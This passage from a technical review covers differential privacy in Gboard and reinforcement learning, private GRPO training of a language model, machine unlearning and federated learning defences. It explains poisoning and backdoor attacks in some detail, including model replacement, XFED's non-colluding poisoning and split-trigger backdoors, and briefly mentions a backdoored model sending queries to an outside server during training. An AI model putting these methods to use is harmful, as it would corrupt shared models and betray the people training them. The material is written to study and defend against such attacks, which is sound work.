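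*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest system, which moves training from phones to Google's servers. Phones upload their data in encrypted form, and only secure hardware on those servers can decrypt it. That hardware runs only programs that Google has listed in a public log, so outsiders can check how the noise is added. The server waits until it has millions of uploads and then spaces out each phone's contributions as widely as possible. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, each phone took part at most 3 times, compared with up to 8 in the old system, so the same privacy guarantee needed much less noise.

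In a live test, the best English model from the new system had $\rho = 0.215$, while the production model had 0.641. People typed equally fast with both. Daly and colleagues call this a threefold smaller privacy budget, but $\varepsilon$ falls by less, from about 8.3 to 4.7, because it depends mainly on the square root of $\rho$. The reduction still matters against an attacker who accepts one false alarm in a thousand, because $\varepsilon = 8.3$ sets no limit on the share of true members the attacker can detect, while $\varepsilon = 4.7$ limits it to about 11%. The new system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Its secure hardware also has known weaknesses.

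Xu reports in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* that people in the field consider $\varepsilon = 10$ reasonable and $\varepsilon = 1$ strong when $\delta$ is small. Calling $\varepsilon = 10$ reasonable depends on the hope that real attackers are much less successful than the guarantee allows in the worst case.

### Why a treatment can't hide the patient

Gboard's users receive a finished model, but a reinforcement learner may choose an action for each user during training, based on that user's private state. If the users are patients and ordinary differential privacy covers the whole sequence of actions, changing one patient's state can only slightly change the probability of any action, including that patient's own treatment.

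Suppose half of a hospital's patients need drug A and half need drug B, and the right drug earns a reward of 1 while the wrong one earns 0. With $\delta = 0$, a patient who needs A can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to receive A as a patient who needs B. The same is true of B. Together, these limits force an average error rate of at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, this is about 27%, so the hospital would give the wrong drug to at least 2,689 of every 10,000 patients on average. More data can't lower this minimum, because it applies even if the hospital knows exactly which drug each patient needs.

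*Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* (Shariff and Sheffet, 2018) proved a general version for contextual bandits, which are reinforcement learning problems with one decision per user. For any $\varepsilon < \ln 2$ and $\delta < 0.25$, every differentially private algorithm has regret that grows linearly with the number of users. An ordinary learner's regret grows more slowly because it makes fewer mistakes as it learns. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023) explains that the difference arises because a private learner must keep choosing every action with some minimum probability, including actions already shown to be bad.

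### Two weaker promises

Joint differential privacy (JDP) removes the patient's own treatment from what the guarantee has to hide. Let $U$ and $U'$ be two sequences of users that differ only in user $k$, and let $M_{-k}$ be everything the learner shows to the other users. The learner satisfies $\varepsilon$-JDP if, for every $k$ and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M_{-k}(U) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M_{-k}(U') \in E].$$

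The hospital can do this by building its policy from noisy statistics and then looking up each patient's true state in that policy. Each treatment depends fully on the patient receiving it but only slightly on any other patient.

Shariff and Sheffet's version of JDP protected a user only from people who came later. In *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees*, Vietri, Balle and colleagues (2020) extended it to decisions over several steps and also protected the user from people who came earlier. They show why the second change matters. Suppose a system announces a running count of patients with some condition, always with the same random error added. Anna sees 43. Ben comes next, then Carla, who doesn't have the condition and sees 44. Neither number alone reveals much about Ben, but if Anna and Carla compare notes, the error cancels and they learn that he has the condition.

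Under JDP, the hospital still sees everything, so patients have to trust it and its security. JDP also doesn't stop anyone who sees a patient's own treatment, such as a pharmacist or an insurer, from drawing conclusions from it. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* rejects JDP because a third party sees the recommendation in its setting.

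Under local differential privacy (LDP), the hospital doesn't need to be trusted. It sends its current policy to the patient's device, which applies the policy and records the resulting trajectory $\tau$. The device then sends back a randomised message $M(\tau)$ that satisfies, for any two trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$,

$$\Pr[M(\tau) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(\tau') \in E].$$

The patient receives the right treatment because the device uses the true state. But the hospital has to learn from messages that would look nearly the same if something quite different had happened.

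Gboard uses local privacy for a simpler task, finding words that people often type but the keyboard doesn't know. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the published list satisfies central differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.315$ once the system has combined the phones' messages anonymously. Each message can contain a lot of noise because the system counts words across a huge number of phones.

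### What the two promises cost

Local privacy makes a count much less accurate than central privacy does. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of 10,000 patients responded to a drug, at $\varepsilon = 1$. Under central privacy, the hospital counts them and adds noise once, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Under local privacy, each patient gives the true answer with a probability of 73% and the false one otherwise. Even after the hospital corrects for the known rate of false answers, the total has a standard deviation of about 96. With a million patients, the standard deviation is still about 1.4 under central privacy but rises to about 960 under local privacy.

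Vietri and colleagues built a learner on such counts. It records how often each action was taken in each state, what reward followed and which state came next, and it adds noise through the same kind of tree that Gboard uses. If the noisy count for a state and action is too low, the learner treats that action as unexplored and worth trying. Privacy therefore requires some extra trials of each action in each state until the true counts are large compared with the noise, after which the noise has very little effect.

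The theory reflects this. Let $S$ and $A$ now be the numbers of states and actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, and $K$ the number of episodes, with one user in each. Vietri and colleagues proved that, ignoring constants and logarithms, some problems force any $\varepsilon$-JDP learner to have a regret of at least

$$\sqrt{HSAK} + \frac{SAH}{\varepsilon}.$$

The first term is present even without privacy. Privacy adds the second term, which doesn't grow with the number of users but doubles if the number of states doubles or $\varepsilon$ halves.

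Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm that comes close to the best possible first term. With $T = KH$ steps in total, its regret is at most about

$$\sqrt{SAH^2T} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}.$$

The first term matches the best any learner can do without privacy in problems whose rules can change from one step of an episode to the next. It is at least as large as the fee once

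$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{S^{1.5}A^{0.5}H^2}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and $\varepsilon = 1$, the learning term matches the privacy term after about 40 million steps, or 4 million patients. Both terms are then 400,000, so the bound is twice what it would be without privacy. The privacy term falls to a tenth of the learning term only after 4 billion steps, or 400 million patients. With 100 states, these step counts are a thousand times larger. Qiao and Wang describe the limit as "privacy for free", but a hospital would take a long time to get close to it.

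These figures come from an upper bound, so the true privacy penalty may be much lower. In the same example, Vietri and colleagues' lower bound on the penalty is only 400, a thousandth of Qiao and Wang's upper bound.

Under LDP, privacy multiplies the regret instead of adding a fixed fee. Richard (2026), in *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy*, gives the best bounds so far for strong privacy ($\varepsilon \le 1$) when the rules stay the same throughout an episode. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee lies between

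$$\frac{HS\sqrt{AK}}{\varepsilon} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{H^2S^2\sqrt{AK}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Without privacy, the regret would be $H\sqrt{SAK}$, so local privacy multiplies it by at least $\sqrt{S}/\varepsilon$. With 10 states and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is a factor of about 3.2. Average regret falls only with the square root of the number of users, so the hospital would need at least 10 times as many patients to reach the same average. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it would need at least 1,000 times as many.

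The two bounds still differ by a factor of $HS$, or 100 in this example. Richard suspects the lower one is close to the truth, because learning over several steps without privacy is only about $H$ times harder than making single decisions. He thinks removing the factor of $S$ will require algorithms that don't estimate every transition probability.

The extra difficulty comes from hiding the state. When a noisy reward arrives, the hospital doesn't know which kind of patient it came from. In Richard's method for single decisions, if a patient's treatment worked, their device prepares a list with a 1 for the patient's state and a 0 for each of the others. It keeps the 1 half the time and, at $\varepsilon = 1$, turns each 0 into a 1 27% of the time. With 10 states, the hospital receives an average of 2.4 false 1s, and half the time the true 1 is missing. In longer episodes, the device reports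 on one randomly chosen step, because describing the whole trajectory would require more noise.

A third arrangement, shuffle differential privacy, lies between the two. Users lightly randomise their messages, and a trusted intermediary mixes them so that the server can't tell who sent which. When the learner makes one decision per user, *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports regret comparable to that of non-private learners under both shuffle and joint privacy. Regret under shuffle privacy has an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a decision.

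### From tables to neural networks

Algorithms that count visits to each state can't work when the state is a camera image or a page of text. Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025), in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, adapted DP-SGD to deep reinforcement learning instead. Their agent collects one trajectory from each of a group of users, works out how each trajectory would change the policy, and clips each change. It then averages the clipped changes, adds noise and updates the policy. They call the guarantee trajectory-level privacy and prove that it implies JDP.

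A learner that acts has a privacy advantage. Each update needs data from the current policy, so the agent uses each trajectory for one update and then discards it. A user's privacy loss therefore doesn't build up over repeated passes the way it does in DP-SGD. Clipping also helps keep training stable, and policy gradient methods such as PPO already limit the size of each update for that reason.

Rio and colleagues found almost no loss in performance on two simple control problems until $\varepsilon$ approached 1. They chose weaker privacy for the simulated robot Hopper, but its mean score still fell from 2,208 to 645 or 809, depending on the noise.

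They also trained agents to dose insulin for simulated diabetic patients. They described the effect of privacy on performance as limited, but their table doesn't support this. At $\varepsilon \approx 8$, the mean score fell from 78.9 to 17.2 in one version of the task and from 99.5 to −24.9 in the other. At $\varepsilon \approx 38$, which is hardly a guarantee, the scores were 109.9 and 20.7 respectively. The margins of error are about 50 points in most cases, so the exact losses are uncertain. Still, there is no sign that the agents learned a useful dosing policy at $\varepsilon \approx 8$.

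### Private training for language models

In RLVR, the sensitive record may be a training question and its reference answer. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) developed what they believe is the first private version of RLVR, based on GRPO.

If a developer clips the gradient of each answer separately, removing one prompt still removes every answer in its group. With eight answers, each with its gradient clipped to length $C$, a single prompt could change the summed gradient by $8C$. The developer would then need eight times as much noise, or would have to accept a guarantee of $8\varepsilon$ for the prompt. The answers also aren't independent, because changing one score changes every advantage in the group.

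Zhao and colleagues therefore combine the gradients of all the answers to a prompt and clip the result once. One prompt can then change the sum by at most $C$, however many answers the model writes. This requires the program to calculate each answer's advantage using only answers to the same prompt. If it also rescaled advantages across the batch, as some training software does, one prompt could alter the gradients of the others and the proof would fail.

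They tested the method at $\varepsilon = 8$ by training a small set of weights added to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. MATH and GSM8K are collections of mathematics problems, and CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Test | Before training | After private GRPO | Gain | Gain without privacy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.1% | 51.6% | 2.5 points | 3.0 points | 85% |
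| GSM8K | 70.7% | 74.3% | 3.6 points | 4.0 points | 90% |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.7% | 71.5% | 4.7 points | 10.5 points | 45% |

The first two percentages, 85% and 90%, are less impressive than they look. Even without privacy, the model gained only three or four points in mathematics, so the noise had little gain to remove. On CommonsenseQA, where there was more to learn, more than half the gain disappeared. The 85% and 90% are also rough comparisons because the non-private mathematics runs used different settings. About half of the gain on MATH under private training came from putting answers in the required format. When Zhao and colleagues also accepted correct answers in other formats, the gain fell from 2.5 points to 1.3.

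The rewards did help, however. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same private training with every advantage set to zero, accuracy barely changed. Private supervised training on worked solutions at the same $\varepsilon$ also didn't clearly improve accuracy in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of a worked solution's limited, noisy gradient goes toward imitating the steps rather than reaching the right answer. On CommonsenseQA, where the target was just the answer, supervised training did as well as GRPO. So a method that learns from its own attempts doesn't always lose more accuracy to privacy than one that learns from a fixed set of answers.

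At $\varepsilon = 8$, an attacker with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% could in theory still detect about 30% of the training prompts. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested how well real attacks work. On MATH, the noise needed for $\varepsilon = 1$ lowered accuracy by only about 0.6 points, which suggests that stronger guarantees may be practical when there is little to learn.

The privacy guarantee covers the trained weights but not what happens during training, such as the queries a backdoored model sends to an outside server.

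### What counts as one record

The same $\varepsilon$ can mean very different things in these systems, because each guarantee protects a different unit.

| Unit | Example | Published guarantee | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | *VaultGemma*: one sequence of 1,024 tokens | $\varepsilon \le 2$ | Text that appears in several sequences |
| Client | Gboard (Daly and colleagues): everything one phone contributes | $\rho = 0.215$, or $\varepsilon \approx 4.7$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ | A person who uses several phones |
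| Trajectory | Insulin dosing (Rio and colleagues): one simulated day | $\varepsilon \approx 8$ or $38$ | A patient who contributes many days |
| Prompt | Private GRPO (Zhao and colleagues): one question with its answer | $\varepsilon = 8$ | A person who supplied many questions |

VaultGemma has the smallest $\varepsilon$ in the table, but its guarantee for a person may be weaker than Gboard's. If someone's data fills three sequences, that person's guarantee is $\varepsilon = 6$. Each trajectory in Rio and colleagues' work covers a single day, yet they treat protecting a trajectory as protecting a patient. A patient who contributes 30 days at $\varepsilon \approx 8$ per day has a combined $\varepsilon$ of about 240, which provides no protection.

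Developers can fix this by clipping each person's combined contribution, as Gboard does for each phone. This usually requires more noise or more people, and developers have to know which records belong to whom.

Whatever unit a privacy guarantee protects, it does not hide what all the records have in common. Every patient's trajectory reflects the same reward function and the same hospital, so removing one patient changes neither. The attacks described earlier that reconstruct rewards or floor plans can therefore succeed against a policy with a valid guarantee. An owner who wants to keep the reward secret needs a definition that treats the reward as the protected record, and would have to accept a policy that reveals little about its goal.

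### Deleting data after training

Someone may ask for their data to be removed after a model has learned from it. The most reliable response is to retrain without the data, which is possible when the dataset is fixed but takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning is meant to reach a similar result by adjusting the existing model.

*Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies how to make an agent forget a whole environment, such as a building where a robot trained, when the owner withdraws it. One method trains the agent further so that it gradually loses its skill in that environment. The other poisons the environment so that the agent learns something false about it. The researchers then check whether an attacker can still infer the environment from the agent's behaviour.

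*TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes individual trajectories from an agent trained offline. It trains the agent to do worse in the states those trajectories contain while maintaining its performance on the remaining data. A separate test then estimates whether the trajectories still influence the agent.

Both methods rely on tests to show that they worked, so a better attack might still find traces of the deleted data. Making the agent worse is also a questionable goal. If a hospital deletes one patient's record, the records of hundreds of similar patients may still support the same treatment, and a policy retrained on them would treat such a patient well. An agent made to perform badly in the deleted patient's states could harm the next patient who enters them. The change could also reveal what the hospital deleted to anyone who has both the old and the new policy.

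A patient's influence is harder to remove from a learner that acts, because the patient's data may already have affected how it treated later patients. Those treatments and their results are in other people's records, so even retraining from scratch on the remaining data doesn't remove the influence completely. JDP limits in advance how much any patient can affect what the learner does for the others. With a small $\varepsilon$, one deletion would hardly change the policy, but the guarantee weakens with each additional person who asks to be forgotten.

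## How does federated learning cope with dishonest participants?

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single weight. Nine send the server an update of 1, and the tenth sends −19. The average is −1, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. Taking the median instead would still give an update of 1.

The tenth client can make the average of $n$ updates equal any value $U$ by sending $nU$ minus the sum of the others. To make the average $-1$ here, it sends $10 \times (-1) - 9 = -19$. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that this attack works against any weighted sum that gives every client a nonzero weight, however many parameters the model has. Their attacker knows the other updates, but one who can only estimate them will still get close to $U$.

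Model poisoning, in which a client manipulates the update it sends, gives an attacker more freedom than data poisoning. A client that only falsifies its data must still train on that data and send the resulting update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this limit with the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. A client that controls its own software can report a gradient of −19, which no false data could produce.

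An attacker may also want to plant a backdoor rather than break the model. If a client trains a backdoored model and submits it unchanged, averaging cancels most of its contribution, and the rest soon disappears from the shared model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges the update so that averaging brings it back to the intended size. With ten clients and a plain average, that means multiplying the update by ten. One submission can be enough, and the method works best late in training. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic in deployed systems because it assumes a more powerful attacker.

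### Replacing the average

Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme updates can't control. The coordinate-wise median uses the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one value from each end removes the −19 and one honest 1, which leaves an average of 1. According to *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), the trimmed mean's guarantee requires the server to trim at least as many values from each end as there are malicious clients. Both rules work only if fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

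More honest clients don't remove the remaining error if the malicious share stays the same. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that with $n$ clients, $m$ examples on each and a malicious share $\alpha$, the trimmed mean's error is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

With 10,000 clients, each holding 100 examples, and 5% of clients malicious, the first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.001. Adding clients shrinks only the second term.

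Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, treats each update as a whole. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. For each update $V_i$ it finds the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it, a set $N_i$, and computes the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|V_i - V_j\|^2.$$

It then applies only the update with the lowest score. In the example with $f = 1$, each honest update has seven neighbours at distance zero and scores 0, while the −19 update scores $7 \times 20^2 = 2{,}800$.

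Two attackers can together defeat a server that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Suppose eight honest clients send 1, one attacker sends −44 and another sends −4. The average is −4, the same as the second attacker's update. That update's squared distances to the others add up to 1,800, compared with 2,050 for an honest client's, so the server picks −4. Krum with $f = 2$ scores each update by its squared distances to only its six nearest neighbours. The honest clients then score 0 and the second attacker scores 150, so Krum picks an honest update.

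Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, so it covers at most three malicious clients out of ten. It also requires honest clients to estimate the true gradient accurately. With ten clients, three of them malicious, the true gradient must be at least about nine times as long as the typical error in an honest client's estimate. Gradients shrink toward the end of training, so this condition becomes harder to meet just when model replacement works best. Larger batches help because they make each client's estimate more accurate.

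The two rules that work parameter by parameter can also have larger errors on large models, because an attacker can shift each parameter slightly and the small shifts add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that the error of both rules can grow with the square root of the number of parameters, unless the honest updates are unusually well behaved. For a model with a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000.

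### Honest clients with unusual data

Now suppose the client that sent −19 is a children's hospital, and lowering the model's weight would improve predictions for its patients. The server receives the same ten numbers as before, so the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all discard the hospital's update, and the resulting model may work poorly for children.

Krum's proof rules this case out by assuming that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Later theory allows clients to differ, but the guarantee weakens as they do. For a slightly modified Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) bounds the squared error by

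$$6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the variance of the honest updates. With 100 clients, that factor is 6.75 for ten attackers and 153 for 49. If the honest clients agree, the variance is close to zero and even 153 does no harm.

When honest clients send different values, attackers can also shift the median without sending anything unusual. Suppose nine honest clients send 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8, with a median of 1, and three attackers all send 0.2. The median falls to 0.7, even though the attackers sent the same value as one of the honest clients. If all nine honest clients had sent 1, the three attackers could not have moved the median.

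Robust rules can therefore have drawbacks even when every participant is honest. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 1,000 clients whose data differed.

| Rule | Malicious clients the theory allows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None | 86.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than half | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | The share trimmed from each end, less than half | 86.6% |
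| Krum | Fewer than $(n-2)/2$ | 46.9% |
| Norm bounding | No established guarantee | 86.6% |

Krum does badly because it uses one client's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum averages the several updates that Krum ranks highest, and it reached 86.2%. Engineers preferred Multi-Krum for years without a proof that it was robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Norm bounding, the simplest defence in the table, clips each client's update as client-level differential privacy does, but adds no noise.

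### Secure aggregation

All of these defences need to examine individual updates. But a server that appears honest could use the same access to reconstruct patients' data by gradient inversion, so many designs hide individual updates from it. The standard method is secure aggregation, which Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017.

Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients, A, B and C, have updates of 1, 1 and −19. A and B share the number 50, A and C share −7, and B and C share 12. In each pair, the client named first adds the number.

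| Client | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +50 − 7 | 44 |
| B | 1 | −50 + 12 | −37 |
| C | −19 | +7 − 12 | −24 |
| Total | −17 | 0 | −17 |

The masks cancel in the sum, so the server gets the right total but can't recover any client's update. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large number, which makes each masked value look completely random. Clients also give each other encrypted shares of their secrets, so if one client drops out, the remaining clients can remove the leftover masks.

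The server learns only that the updates from all ten clients in the opening example total −10. Nine clients may have sent 1 and the tenth −19, or all ten may have honestly sent −1. The server can't take a median or compute Krum's distances, because both require the separate numbers. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, describe privacy and defence against poisoning as opposite goals, because privacy methods try to make clients' updates indistinguishable and most poisoning defences depend on telling them apart.

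### Inspecting hidden updates

One remedy is to make each client prove that its hidden update is within a limit. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing anything else about the update. If the limit is 2, the attacker in the example can send at most −2, and the average is 0.7 instead of −1. The attacker still pulls the model in the wrong direction, only more slowly. A proof of size can't show that an update is honest. In each round, every client also has to compute a proof covering all its parameters, which is a heavy load for a phone, and the server has to check all the proofs.

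Trusted hardware, which Gboard's newest training system already uses, could inspect the updates inside the server and release only the filtered result. In principle it can run any filtering rule, including Krum, although Krum compares every pair of clients, and 1,000 clients would require 499,500 comparisons of whole models. Clients also have to trust the manufacturer, and a single flaw in the hardware could expose all of them.

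Group-wise aggregation gives up some privacy instead. The server divides the ten clients into five pairs and runs secure aggregation within each. It receives the totals 2, 2, 2, 2 and −18, and their median is 2, or 1 per client. But each client's update is now combined with only one other instead of nine, and a server that colludes with the client's partner can subtract the partner's update from the total to recover the client's. The defence also tolerates fewer attackers. Three malicious clients in different pairs can corrupt three of the five totals, so 30% of the clients can control a median that would normally withstand any share below half. Larger groups protect privacy better but let an even smaller share of clients control the median.

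Other designs split the work between two servers that must not collude. They are faster than most single-server schemes based on encryption, but subtle mistakes have made several of them insecure. ShieldFL, one such design, hid every update behind the same random noise. Anyone who saw the masked updates and knew one of the originals could work out the noise and remove it from the rest. Wu and colleagues found this flaw and proposed a replacement that keeps updates private even if one server is dishonest, though that server can still corrupt the model by tampering with the calculation.

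Another option is to remove the server and record updates on a blockchain. According to Wu and colleagues, this adds delay and a great deal of communication, and the open record creates new privacy problems.

### How serious are the attacks?

The 2019 paper on local model poisoning describes an attack designed to defeat the robust aggregation rules. The attackers estimate which way honest clients are moving the model, then push it the other way as far as the server's rule allows, while avoiding conspicuous updates. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, later ran this attack with 10 of 50 clients malicious. It cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 80% to 28% when the server used the trimmed mean.

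Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, objected that experiments on poisoning attacks typically gave the attacker an unrealistically large share of the clients, from 20% to 50%. For an app with a billion installations, such as Gboard, 25% would be 250 million phones. An attacker who bought the phones would pay about \$25 for each, and would then have to break into their software, avoid detection, and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% a realistic upper limit for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which is easier to arrange. For such an app, even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which would cost about \$2.5 million.

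The share of malicious clients matters because the server samples only a few clients in each round. If it picks 50 at random and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, an attacker takes part about once every 200 rounds. If 20% are malicious, each round includes ten attackers on average.

Their own attacks, which aimed to lower accuracy in general, had these effects on a plain average:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
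|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The last column shows that accuracy under plain averaging falls by ten points on FEMNIST and nine on Purchase, which makes it hard to accept Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that even this method is highly robust. They acknowledge that a fall from 85% to around 80% would matter commercially and might go unnoticed, because the operator wouldn't know what accuracy to expect. Their case for simple defences is much stronger, since accuracy usually fell by less than one point with norm bounding or another robust rule, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Limiting how much data each client could contribute was also very effective against data poisoning.

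These experiments leave out backdoors, which needn't lower overall accuracy, and assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts. The percentages don't apply to a group of ten hospitals, where one malicious member makes up 10% of the group and takes part in every round. Data poisoning failed in tests on groups of this kind, even against a plain average. For model poisoning, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on the members' contracts and professionally maintained software, which make an attack less likely but don't limit the damage if one happens.

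### Attackers who work alone or take turns

Earlier attacks usually needed malicious clients to exchange information, but the XFED attack by Mouri and colleagues does not. Each infected device has access only to its own data and the shared models it receives. It uses the change in the shared model between rounds to estimate how far it can stray from an honest update. Mouri and colleagues call this the first study of model poisoning without collusion, although *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) had already studied a single malicious client that tried to make the model misclassify chosen inputs.

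One XFED experiment simulated 50,000 clients, with 500 taking part in each round. Without an attack, the models recognised 71% to 76% of handwritten characters. The attack reduced accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points under the median, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and by about 65 to 68 points under four newer defences. The smallest drop, less than two points, was under FLTrust. FLTrust keeps a small trusted dataset on the server, computes its own update from that data, and gives less weight to clients whose updates point in a different direction.

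The attackers no longer have to communicate, but the attack still needs many of them. In this experiment, 20% of clients, or 10,000 devices, were malicious, while the limit proposed by Shejwalkar and colleagues would allow only five. Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could infect that many phones. Malware has spread widely before, but here it would also have to reach phones that take part in training and alter the training software without being noticed.

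Attackers can also behave honestly in some rounds to gain the server's trust. A server that discards a fixed share of updates every round then loses honest updates when few clients attack, and may keep malicious ones when many do. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such attackers on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The table gives accuracy when up to 10% or up to 60% of the clients sent slightly altered updates in a given round.

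| Rule | No attack | Up to 10% | Up to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 16.7% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

Two attackers out of 20 halved the accuracy of median aggregation, although in theory it tolerates almost ten. A bound on the error gives little protection when honest updates vary widely. FLTrust, which held up well against XFED, also lost 24 points of accuracy here.

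EnCAgg can survive a malicious majority because at least two clients are known to be honest, and the server looks for updates that resemble theirs. A consortium might be able to vouch for two of its hospitals, but it is harder to see how Google could vouch for two phones, or why the typing on those phones would represent everyone else's. The experiments don't compare attackers who switch with attackers who poison every round, so they don't show how much switching helped.

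In a distributed backdoor attack, several clients each plant one piece of a trigger, such as one of four small bars in the corner of a picture. Researchers had reported that this worked better than one client planting the whole trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, reviewed 19 studies and found that none had compared the split trigger with the same number of attackers each planting the whole trigger. They made that comparison in 875 training runs, most with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round.

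Using several attackers instead of one raised the backdoor's success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and unsplit versions were tuned equally well. In one test, a single attacker who submitted four poisoned updates did almost as well as four attackers who submitted one each. The number of poisoned updates that reach the model therefore matters much more than how the attackers divide the trigger. This supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' insistence on realistic numbers of attackers, though four attackers in 100 is also far above their limit.

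Models trained on pieces of the trigger usually responded to a single piece almost as strongly as to the whole trigger. The median success rate with one piece was 86% of the rate with the whole trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the whole trigger. A defender who removes the whole trigger and tests only for that may leave working pieces behind.

### Many machines, one owner

Training in a data centre is also distributed. Blanchard and colleagues mention an image classifier that Google reportedly trained on 16,000 processors in 2012. As in federated learning, each machine computes an update from its share of the data and a server combines the updates. One faulty machine can ruin a plain average just as an attacker can. The published version of the Krum paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs and network delays among the causes of such faults.

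The operator of a data centre can usually inspect each machine's updates, because it owns the data and has no need to hide the updates from itself. It can also shuffle the examples so that every machine receives a similar mixture. A machine whose updates stand out is then probably faulty, which is the situation Krum's proof assumes. If unsure, the operator can give the same batch to a second machine and compare the results. Blanchard and colleagues point out that repeating every calculation would defeat the purpose of sharing the work, but an operator can do it for a suspicious machine or a random sample. A federated server can't repeat any client's calculation, because it doesn't have the client's data.

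In decentralised federated learning, participants exchange models directly with their neighbours instead of through a central server. They still accept updates from machines that somebody else controls, so dishonest participants can still do harm. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) shows that the damage depends on which participants the attacker controls. A poisoned update spreads from neighbour to neighbour and may fade on the way, whereas one that gets past a central server's filter reaches everyone in one round.

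The risk comes from participants controlling their own data and training, not from distributing the work. A company that runs federated averaging across ten of its own warehouses can inspect the data on any machine and rerun its training. A company that rents strangers' computers to train an ordinary deep network faces much the same problem as a federated server, except that it still has the data and can check their work.

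## What changes when reinforcement learning itself is distributed?

When the participants in federated learning are reinforcement learners, each one also controls an environment that the server usually can't see. How much an attacker gains from this depends on how the learners are connected.

### Four ways to distribute the learning

One operator can run many copies of an agent in parallel to collect experience faster. Qi, Zhou and colleagues note in their 2021 survey, *Federated Reinforcement Learning*, that such systems usually gather all the agents' data, parameters or gradients on a central server. The operator owns every machine and can rerun anything that looks wrong, much as in a data centre.

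In multi-agent learning, several agents act in the same environment, so each agent's behaviour is part of what the others learn from. A warehouse robot that blocks an aisle whenever others approach can teach them to avoid that aisle, without sending a false message or tampering with their sensors. Agents also change one another's data as they learn, so a sudden shift in that data is weak evidence of an attack.

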